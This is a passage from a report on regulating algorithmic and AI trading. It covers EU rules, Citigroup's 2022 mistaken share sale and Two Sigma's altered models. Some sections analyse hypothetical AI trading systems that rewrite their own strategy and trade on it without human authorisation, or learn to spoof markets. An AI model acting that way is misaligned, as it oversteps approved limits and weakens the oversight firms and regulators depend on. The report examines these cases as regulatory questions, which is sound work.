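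These duties are hard to meet with a general-purpose AI model. A firm that takes trading signals from a language model on a developer's servers may know little about how the developer trained it, and the developer might update it without notice. ESMA says that changes such as a new data feed or outside provider should prompt firms to consider new tests. An unannounced model update could alter the signals just as much, so the firm would need a contract that fixed the model's version or gave the firm time to test a new one.

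### Systems that keep learning

RTS 6 does not mention machine learning, and its requirements best fit an algorithm that changes only when a new version is approved. How they apply to a learning system depends largely on what counts as a material change. ESMA's definition includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour. Read literally, that would cover almost any retraining, since a firm retrains a model to change its behaviour. But ESMA only calls it good practice to "consider" a new test after retraining.

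The rules come closest to forbidding a form of autonomy outright in the case of a system that rewrites its own strategy and immediately trades on the new version. A designated person must authorise any substantial update before the system trades on it, though the system may write the new strategy, run the tests and prepare the records itself.

Regular retraining is lawful but can become expensive. A firm that retrains 100 strategies every week and treats each retraining as a substantial update needs 5,200 authorisations a year, or about 20 every working day. RTS 6 allows a lighter review for smaller changes, and software can do much of the testing. However, a person who authorises 20 updates a day may stop reading them, and the firm would then get little benefit from human approval.

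Firms could avoid this by treating each retraining as minor, but small changes add up. Suppose a model's average order grows by 2% with each weekly recalibration, and the firm counts a 10% increase as material. If it compares each version only with the previous week's, it will never see a material change, even though the average order will be about 2.8 times its original size after a year. If it instead compares each version with the last one it tested, the increase passes 10% in the fifth week. ESMA does not prescribe a method or a threshold.

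A firm has more freedom if it tests the learning process as part of the algorithm. For example, it might test an execution algorithm at shares of market volume from 5% to 15%, then let the algorithm adjust its share within that range according to recent results. The firm could argue that each adjustment is part of the behaviour it tested, though ESMA's broad definition leaves some doubt about this. The argument also weakens as the system gains more ways to change. A firm can test one setting across a range, but a large neural network has far too many possible states to test them all.

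The rules are weakest when an algorithm's behaviour changes but its software does not, as when an AI agent adds to its memory. In *AI in Capital Markets*, AFM points out that new data or feedback from the market can make a self-learning algorithm drift in the same way. Nobody has then made a change that would require authorisation, so the firm has to notice the drift through monitoring or the annual validation. AFM wants firms to keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to a model's objective and human interventions, and to show that their safeguards still work after retraining. But these records would contain little about drift that comes only from new data.

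RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA infers from this that algorithms should be explainable and that a firm should be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, which goes further than the binding text. A compliance officer can understand a neural network's data, objective, limits and test results without being able to say why it bought a particular share. Even quite opaque models can comply if regulators accept a general account, but many of the most advanced models could not if regulators want reasons for individual trades.

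ESMA does not treat opacity as a reason to keep AI out of trading. It notes that some firms already use deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It asks firms to account for the full range of these signals when they set pre-trade limits. This is sensible, because a limit on order size works even if no one understands why the model produced the signal.

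### Trading under the AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, adds little to the rules on trading. It applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, such a system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition probably covers a model that has learned from past prices but not a simple execution algorithm that follows a fixed schedule.

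The Act prohibits some AI systems and imposes strict obligations on those it classes as high-risk. Systems that deal directly with people face fewer obligations, mainly to disclose that they are AI. Most other systems face no specific rules. The high-risk category is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and Euronews (2025) gives the analysis of CVs, school exams and loan applications as examples. Trading algorithms do not assess individuals in this way, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading. ESMA notes that the list is reviewed annually, so trading could be added.

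In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, the legal scholar Alessio Azzutti argues that the AI Act should treat trading as a high-risk use because failures in capital markets can harm society as a whole. He compares the Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems with Article 17(2) of MiFID II and finds the Act more detailed on risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. He also notes that the last major reform of EU trading rules came about a decade ago, before the latest generation of AI systems. He proposes that regulators rank AI applications by their methods, their capability and how much depends on them.

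Comparing the AI Act with Article 17(2) alone exaggerates the gap, because that paragraph mainly concerns what firms must report to regulators. RTS 6 already covers risk controls, testing and record-keeping in detail, and its requirement for two independent monitors and alerts within five seconds is stricter than a general duty of human oversight. Azzutti's argument is stronger on data, since RTS 6 does not regulate the quality of the data used to train a model. High-risk status would also place duties on the companies that supply AI systems, whereas MiFID II leaves the trading firm to obtain what it needs from them by contract. It would not require a person to approve each order, because the AI Act's rule on human oversight requires only that people be able to supervise a system and intervene, which RTS 6 already requires in practice.

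The opposing view is that existing rules already cover AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports that AFM takes this position on the rules for controlled and ethical business operations. AFM adds that using a self-learning model does not reduce a trading firm's responsibility for the outcome. Technology-neutral rules also have the advantage that regulators need not rewrite them for every new kind of model.

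Among the asset managers AFM surveyed, 26% had no policy on AI, and 72% had no technical or procedural controls for generative AI. These firms are not necessarily algorithmic traders, but the figures suggest that a general duty does not automatically lead firms to build specific controls. AFM questions whether current methods of monitoring markets are adequate for self-learning models. It wants regulators to set clear standards of accountability before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale.

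Under either approach, several models could pass their tests individually and still destabilise a market together, for example by all selling in response to the same signal. RTS 6 requires each firm to test its own algorithms, and the AI Act's high-risk rules likewise assess one system at a time. Pre-trade limits on individual firms would reduce the damage, but no single firm could test for the combined effect.

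### Changes in late 2026

The EU's amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes delays for high-risk systems, new prohibited categories and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. None of these changes brings trading into the high-risk category. The rules for listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Even if the EU added trading to the list immediately, firms would have almost a year before the obligations applied.

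The main requirements of Article 17 and RTS 6 have stayed the same. The text published by Better Regulation shows that Article 17 now refers to the EU's separate law on digital resilience. The Dutch regulator no longer expects firms to cover business continuity and IT security in their annual RTS 6 assessment. In October 2026 ESMA withdrew some of its Q&As on market rules. EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026) describes them as outdated guidance, so their removal did not change firms' legal duties.

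A broader reform of MiFID II is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a paper for talks between member states, lists six trading topics for discussion. These include the authorisation of exchanges and the minimum size of price movements, but not controls on algorithms.

However, regulators are paying more attention to how firms use AI. Teleborsa's *L'ESMA e le autorità nazionali esamineranno l'uso dell'AI nei servizi di investimento* (2026) reported on 1 December that ESMA and national authorities will jointly review this use during 2027. They will examine who in a firm is responsible for its AI tools, how the firm approves new uses and supervises outside suppliers, and whether human oversight is adequate. The review covers services to investors, such as chatbots and tools that support investment decisions, so it may reveal less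 about firms that trade only with their own money.

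## Citigroup's mistaken share sale of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities company meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Nordic share prices crashed during the mistaken sale of European shares, and the crash led ESMA to review pre-trade controls. Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) contains a minute-by-minute account of the morning, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers four years of weak controls before the sale.

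### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. Because a spreadsheet tool that traders used to build such baskets wasn't working, the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, at 8:54 a.m.

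PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size of the order, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The data feed that supplied this price was down, so PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. If PTE had required a price before continuing, it would probably have stopped the mistake at that point.

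### The 711 warnings

At 8:56, PTE opened a window listing 711 warnings. According to the PRA, 65 of these were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled 40 screens, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll through it. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without reading to the end.

The desk had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, and this one was worth more than 4,000 times that. But the missing market data affected this check too, so its warning, at the bottom of the list, stated only that PTE could not find the basket's value.

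The hard blocks then removed 58 orders, worth $248 billion in all, because each was for more than $2 billion or more than 200 million shares. A final window showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

Poor design explains why the trader missed something in a list of 711 lines, but it is a weaker explanation for missing the error in the final window, which showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Habit may partly explain this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar window and sent an order with the wrong price limits. That trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months before that order, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate.

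People approved the order at every stage before it left PTE, but this did not stop the error. A better warning might have. The FCA argues that a well-designed warning makes a trader pause and review the order, and a short message giving the basket's true value would have been much harder to miss. Under ESMA's later guidance, soft blocks should be harder to dismiss, and repeated ones should alert the staff who monitor trading. The 646 soft warnings from Citigroup's single basket would easily have counted as repeated.

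### What the automatic limits stopped

The 291 orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system. It rejected seven because of missing data and market holidays, and began selling the other 284 at 8:56:40. Its execution algorithm was supposed to spread each sale over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. But the orders were so large that even small slices overwhelmed the market.

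As the orders traded, four controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 of them. Most of these suspensions probably came from a cap on message rates, since the PRA counted 234 alerts from that control. This is what had happened to the basket by the time the trader cancelled it:

| Part of the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
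| Suspended by CitiSmart during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444 billion |

Automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, but still allowed sales worth 24 times what the trader had intended. The hard blocks stopped as much as they did only because the mistake was so large. If the basket had been a hundredth of the size, or $4.4 billion, the average order would have been about $13 million, and probably none would have reached the $2 billion limit.

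The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have stopped every order. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have stopped them all, but Citigroup applied that block only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

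Another limit had become too loose. CitiSmart suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup raised this percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

Within two weeks Citigroup had added the two missing hard blocks and restored the 5% limit. It also cut the maximum value of each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. That change alone would have limited the 291 orders sent to CitiSmart to a total of at most $73 billion, instead of $196 billion.

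The new limit on the whole basket was $4 billion, the same as in New York, so a basket nearly three times as large as the $1.4 billion actually sold could still pass. But the algorithm would then have spread the sale over the whole day, at roughly a tenth of the speed. That would have disturbed prices less and given people more time to notice the mistake.

### Who noticed

Besides the trader, two teams were supposed to monitor these orders as they traded. The first had staff on leave and, at 8:48, minutes before the mistake, handed its work to a desk that mainly handled external clients' orders. Within six seconds of the first sale, that desk had received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. All the alerts could be traced to a single desk and trader, but nobody passed them on. As prices fell, the covering desk was answering clients' questions about the fall, and phoning other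 desks and reading newswires to find the cause.

The second team watched for disorderly trading across all of the bank's markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about message rates, so the team missed most of the sale. It emailed the covering desk at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply and followed up four hours later. The first alerts had arrived almost immediately and nobody acted on them, so faster alerts would have made little difference.

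The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while using a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in shares that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, concentrated in Europe and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the basket and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. If the $800 million came entirely from the mistaken basket, Citigroup sold roughly another $600 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

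In a statement quoted by Banking Dive, Citigroup described "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". The correction was quick, but another $24.6 billion of shares could still have traded, over 17 times what Citigroup had sold, and no automatic control had stopped those orders in the first 14 minutes. The trader noticed that the bank's position made no sense given what the client had asked for, and none of the limits checked for that mismatch.

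It was largely luck that the trader looked at 9:07 rather than an hour later. A hard block would have stopped the basket before Citigroup sold any shares. A program could also have compared the position with the client's deal, if someone had recorded the deal correctly.

An earlier accident at the same company is better evidence for keeping people involved. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its order router that duplicated one elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Four months later the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it by hand. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring teams did, because the disabled control could not send them alerts.

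Traders could also change some limits themselves. In just over a year, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quoted prices to clients, without the approval that company policy required. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Such a test might have revealed the gap between PTE and CitiSmart. Automatic limits therefore need people to test them and control who can change them.

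### Falling prices and the fines

Within five minutes of the first sale, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, reported falls of 7.9% in Sweden's main index, over 5% in Belgium's and around 3% in the Netherlands'. Sweden's index fell sharply even though the Stockholm exchange already had circuit breakers for individual stocks (BloombergQuint, *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*).

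Both British regulators write that the sale "coincided" with the fall, which leaves open how much of the fall Citigroup caused. Given the timing, the sale was very probably the main cause. But it took place on a public holiday in Britain, and the same orders might have moved prices less on a day with more buyers.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61,646,200, or about $78 million. Without a 30% discount for settling early, the total would have been about £88 million. The FCA based its fine on the revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got the hard block that London lacked, so Citigroup's delay in adding the block in London increased the fine.

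Germany's regulator, BaFin, also fined the bank's German subsidiary €12,975,000 (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it.

The British fines alone were over 60% larger than the trading loss, whereas Knight Capital's fine was a small fraction of its loss. Banks weighing the cost of better limits against the likely fine now have more reason to pay for the limits. However, the PRA's fine also punished failings going back to April 2018, including in trading controls that the PRA had repeatedly warned about, so a firm with a cleaner record could expect a smaller fine for a similar accident. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

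### What regulators checked afterwards

After the crash, ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of EU investment firms. In January 2024 they began a fuller review of how firms set their limits, used hard and soft blocks, monitored alerts and outsourced trading outside the EU (announced in ESMA, 2024). The review ended in mid-2025. Most firms had the controls, but the way they ran them was "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

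In Finland's part of the review, the Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that compliance staff at some firms appeared to have no role in these controls. At one firm, the risk managers had no role either. The trading side then handled the alerts by itself, much as Citigroup's trader had handled the 711 warnings.

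The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's FCA covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. At some firms, though, responsibility for the controls was unclear or compliance staff understood them poorly. Some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. Certain firms went beyond the rules by having a senior manager approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

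These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about banks such as Citigroup, where an order may pass through several systems built for different purposes. The FCA also relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. In November 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors judged its main automatic checks in electronic trading to be effective, two months before the bank accidentally disabled one of them. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms. By September 2025 the FCA had made no further data requests, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

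The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, says firms should keep their trading controls robust and that the FCA will keep monitoring algorithms, because firms increasingly rely on them for both execution and investment decisions. It also says firms that use AI should decide who is accountable for it and test it rigorously before deployment. But the work planned for the year under trading controls and financial resilience mostly concerns firms' capital, funding and wind-down plans, and includes no new review of order limits. The FCA also wants fewer prescriptive checks in wholesale markets and more freedom for firms to judge risks themselves. Banks in London therefore still largely set their own limits on the size of the basket a trader can sell.

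## Two Sigma's altered models and the people who answer for algorithms

British regulators fined Citigroup over its mistaken sale but announced no cases against its executives. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager that chooses investments with computer models, and it too penalised the company but none of its managers. The SEC found that an employee had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen of these models while the firm was using them to trade clients' money. Two Sigma had known for years that its staff could make such changes.

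### How an employee could alter live models

A trading model consists of code, which sets out a calculation, and parameters, the numbers the calculation uses. Suppose a model forecasts a share's return by multiplying a signal by 0.2. If someone changes 0.2 to 0.8, every forecast becomes four times as large and the fund may trade far more, even though the code is the same.

Two Sigma guarded its code more closely than its parameters. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes a secure file called the Jar, which held the model code for live trading and which only the firm's engineers could update. But staff had full read and write access to a database that held the parameters of some live models. The researchers who designed models, known as modellers, worked under one founder and the engineers under the other, according to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund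 Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*. The database therefore let modellers bypass the check that the Jar gave engineers over their work.

Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not deal with it until August 2023. An employee, Jian Wu, allegedly began altering models in November 2021, so the firm had more than two and a half years to restrict access before any harm occurred.

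According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu changed at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create. He told Two Sigma that they produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of a share for each model that favours it. If three models favour the share but two are copies of the third, the fund buys $30 million on the evidence of one model. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended.

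Limits on order size do little against this kind of fault, because each order can be ordinary. Knight Capital's fault lasted 45 minutes, whereas the alleged changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months.

### Gains, losses and penalties

The changes cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid during the SEC's investigation. In October 2023, the firm had told investors the losses were about $170 million. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that other funds did about $450 million better than they would have without the changes. Those gains could not offset the losses because they belonged to different investors.

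If those figures are right, the altered models earned the funds as a whole about $280 million more than the intended ones would have. Checking only total profit would not have revealed a problem, and a limit on total losses would not have helped either.

Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The SEC found that the firm had breached its duty to clients, lacked adequate written procedures and failed to supervise Wu. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied these findings. The penalties also covered its separate practice of requiring departing staff to declare that they had not complained to any government agency. The penalties and repayments totaled $255 million, and restricting access to a database would surely have cost far less.

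### The cases against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Wu for fraud, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced criminal charges. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, lists one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC wants the court to make Wu give up his gains with interest and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working for investment advisers.

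Wu allegedly altered the models to increase his pay, which rose from $2.8 million for 2021 to about $23 million for 2022. Prosecutors allege that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, waited for the firm to approve them and then changed their parameters. When Two Sigma discovered the changes, he allegedly made more to hide the earlier ones.

Wu had denied responsibility for the losses in a December 2023 court filing. Mint quotes him blaming "Two Sigma’s abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions". He also said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings against the firm support his complaint about weak controls. If unapproved changes really were common, prosecutors may find it harder to prove that he knew his own were forbidden. But that would not explain why he misled the firm about what his models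 did or covered up his changes, if he did either.

Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. American federal courts do not normally begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so the criminal case cannot go far until he appears or the authorities arrest him. The SEC could win its civil suit by default if he never responds. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment by December 2026, so the claims against him remain allegations.

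### Registering the people who build algorithms

The SEC's order held Two Sigma responsible as a company. Some regulators also want to know in advance which people are responsible for an algorithm. Since 30 January 2017, FINRA has required people at American brokers to register as Securities Traders and pass the Series 57 exam if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work day to day. *Regulatory Notice 16-21* describes the requirement, which is now part of FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*.

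SEC (2016), the order that approved the rule, explains FINRA's reasoning. Brokers' algorithms had sent inaccurate orders and too many messages, and broken the rules on short selling. FINRA thought developers who knew securities law would make fewer such mistakes, so the rule now requires developers to meet the same standard of knowledge as traders. The only comment letter on the proposal supported it.

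Most programmers do not have to register. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that codes it, both must register, but the junior developers need not. FINRA wants at least one person to understand both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product will comply with the rules. When a committee designs an algorithm, the broker has good reason to put someone in charge, because otherwise each member may count as primarily responsible, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *The New FINRA Registration Requirement* (2016).

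If a broker buys a finished algorithm and does not significantly modify it, nobody has to register as its developer. If the broker commissions an algorithm from an outside company, the broker's employee who directs that company's work must register. In every case, whoever monitors the algorithm's performance must be a registered Securities Trader, and the broker is responsible for what the algorithm does.

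The rule would probably not have applied to Wu. It covers brokers' staff, and he worked for an investment adviser. It also excludes programs that only generate trading ideas and cannot send orders themselves or through a linked router, and Wu's models produced forecasts. Even at a broker, it is unclear whether his changes would have counted as significant modifications. FINRA generally defines these as changes to an algorithm's code that affect its logic, but Wu allegedly changed parameters in a database. FINRA does count replacing a benchmark that a strategy uses, so it might count some parameter changes too.

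An exam does little to stop someone who intends to deceive an employer. Registration is more useful against honest mistakes, and it gives investigators a name to start with.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier plan would have required bank managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped it before it took effect.

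Since 2018 the PRA has expected banks to name a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. Below that level, firms must certify every year that certain staff are fit and proper for their jobs, including those who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm, approve material changes to one, or monitor whether it complies with the rules. FINRA, by contrast, also covers the people who build algorithms. In July 2025 the UK Treasury proposed to remove the certification requirement from legislation so that regulators could design a lighter version.

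Regulators have penalised few senior managers for failing to take reasonable steps. One is Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, whom the PRA fined £81,620 in April 2023. After TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not get into their accounts. The company that built and ran the system had assured TSB that it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check. An executive who lets an AI system trade because its supplier calls it safe could be in a similar position.

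Two Sigma's weakness would have been a fairly easy case under such a regime. Staff had reported it, the fix was simple, and an executive responsible for the models would have struggled to justify a delay of more than four years. Establishing which executive was responsible might have been harder. The two founders had to agree on most decisions, and in 2023 the firm told the SEC that their poor relationship was a material risk. Their dispute has continued since they stepped down as joint chief executives in 2024. According to Hindustan Times, the firm said in a regulatory filing that it is "in dispute" whether one member of its management committee is also a co-chief executive. A British regulator would insist on a clear answer, which may be one of the regime's main benefits.

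### Regulation Automated Trading

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed a more demanding set of rules for futures trading, called Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required unregistered firms that traded futures algorithmically with their own money to register with the CFTC if they had direct electronic access to an exchange. These firms and others that traded algorithmically would have had to test their algorithms, install pre-trade controls and send compliance reports to the exchanges.

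Firms would also have had to keep their source code (the human-readable text of a program) and make it available to the CFTC and the Department of Justice on request, without a subpoena. The CFTC wanted to be able to read the code after a market disruption to find out what a program was designed to do, instead of relying on the firm's account.

Trading firms objected most strongly to this. A futures firm's code can contain its whole strategy, and a competitor who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it. The firms doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Their fear became more plausible in 2017, when the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings. Prosecutors also treat source code as valuable property. Mint mentions the January 2025 indictment of Richard Ho, a former Headlands Technologies trader, for allegedly stealing the firm's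 code.

The critics also had a legal argument. A firm that receives a subpoena can challenge it in court before handing anything over, and the proposal would have removed that step. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who became the agency's chairman in 2017, opposed the provision for this reason.

The CFTC had tried to meet these objections in November 2016 with a revised proposal. Under it, the agency could have seen source code only with a subpoena or a special request approved by a vote of the commissioners. Critics replied that the special request still bypassed the courts. The revision also limited registration to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which cut the CFTC's estimate of affected firms from about 420 to 120.

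The new threshold showed a weakness in using registration to control risk, because average volume is a poor guide to the damage a program could do on its worst day. The fund manager in the 2010 flash crash set out to sell 75,000 contracts in one day. Averaged over six months, or about 125 trading days, that is only 600 a day, so a firm that made one such sale and no other trades would have been far below the threshold.

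Other objections were more practical. Firms that rented software could not hand over code they had never seen or vouch for the supplier's testing. Many also thought the detailed requirements would duplicate existing controls and soon become outdated. These were good reasons to change the proposal, but they did not resolve the CFTC's concern that, after a disruption, it would have to rely on a firm's own account of its program.

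The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020 and that December adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls. It must also promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption, including the cause and the remedy.

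The principles cover orders from every trader, registered or not, and exchanges can update their controls without waiting for a new regulation. However, the CFTC expected exchanges to comply largely with measures they already had, so the principles may have changed little in practice. Exchanges also earn fees from their busiest traders, which gives them a reason not to make the controls too strict. The CFTC can still obtain source code with a subpoena.

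### When a system changes its own strategy

FINRA's registration rule is based on the assumption that people conceive and build all algorithms, as ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016) points out. That assumption is becoming less reliable. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some brokers are looking at AI agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders with varying levels of human oversight.

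Suppose a broker's system trades only when two signals agree. Overnight, it rewrites its own code to require only one, and it trades on the new version the next morning. This appears to be a significant modification because the new code changes the strategy's logic. Under FINRA's notice, a Securities Trader must perform significant modifications made within the firm. A program cannot pass the Series 57 or register as one, so on a literal reading the system is not allowed to make this change.

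FINRA would probably accept a more practical reading, in which the developer is the person who directs the system. It already treats outside suppliers this way, since the employee who directs the supplier has to register even if the supplier writes all the code. For a system that writes its own code, the developer would be whoever sets its objective and decides what it may change. The broker could comply by registering that person, and the system could keep rewriting itself.

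This person, however, may not be able to do what FINRA expects. A lead developer can read a colleague's code and judge whether it complies with the rules, while someone who sets a system's objective can judge the objective but may never see the strategy the system creates overnight. The broker's registered developer would then know little more about the current strategy than anyone else.

The literal wording can also be too loose. FINRA's definition might not cover a neural network that learns from yesterday's trades, because learning changes its parameters but usually not its code. The European test of a material change handles this case better because it depends on behaviour. The CFTC's original demand for source code would have had the same problem, since a neural network's code may reveal little about how it trades. Most of what it has learned is in its parameters. The 2016 revision also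 covered logs of a system's activity, which would be more useful to an investigator.

Other duties apply no matter who or what wrote or last changed the strategy. A broker must have a registered person monitoring the algorithm and is responsible for its trades. A British senior manager is responsible for a business area, and an exchange must check incoming orders. None of these duties forbids a system from changing itself.

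Much would then depend on what counts as reasonable steps for a senior manager. Keeping records is an obvious start, although records help to explain a failure afterwards and do not prevent it. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's suggestions for monitoring generative AI, which include logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors.

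To prevent one, the firm has to restrict what the system can change. Suppose a system can adjust ten settings, each with five possible values. That makes about 9.8 million combinations, which is probably too many to test thoroughly. With three adjustable settings there are only 125, and the firm could test them all overnight. A manager who locked the other seven would have a much better defence than one who left all ten adjustable, though the system might make less money.

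Some controls that suit ordinary models would not work for a system that is supposed to change itself. A firm like Two Sigma could have software compare every live model with its approved version each minute and raise an alarm at any difference. This would probably have caught Wu's alleged changes on the first day, but in a self-changing system the alarm would go off constantly. The firm would instead need to monitor what the system does, for example by measuring how closely each model's forecasts match those of other models. This might have revealed the copying at Two Sigma, and it works whether a person or a program made the change.

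Even under a careful manager, a strategy could pass every test and then fail in a way nobody had foreseen. The firm might still have to pay, but the manager would probably have taken reasonable steps, so no individual would be liable. Critics could fairly object that this rewards managers for using systems that are hard to understand. The best reply is that using such a system without tight limits may itself be unreasonable. Managers can hardly claim they didn't know the danger, since FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

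Personal liability may also restrict autonomy more than the wording of the rules suggests. The firm and its clients get most of the profit if a self-changing system does well, but the responsible manager could be fined and lose their career if it fails. Managers may well insist on approving every change of strategy as a result, even where no rule requires it.

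## Michael Coscia's conviction and the problem of proving a machine's intent

Knight Capital and Citigroup sent their orders by mistake, and regulators could penalise both without proving intent. Other trading offences depend on intent, including spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. The United States made spoofing a crime in 2010, and in 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, in the first federal prosecution under the new law. Coscia's computer programs placed the orders, and prosecutors proved his intent partly through the instructions he had given his programmer. If a trading system learned to spoof by itself, there might be no such instructions.

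### How spoofing works

Spoofing exploits the fact that other traders can see the order book. Suppose a trader wants to buy five corn futures contracts at $3.04 a bushel, but the cheapest sellers want $3.05. The trader adds orders to sell 200 contracts, with no intention of selling them:

| | Contracts wanted at $3.04 | Contracts for sale at $3.05 |
|---|---|---|
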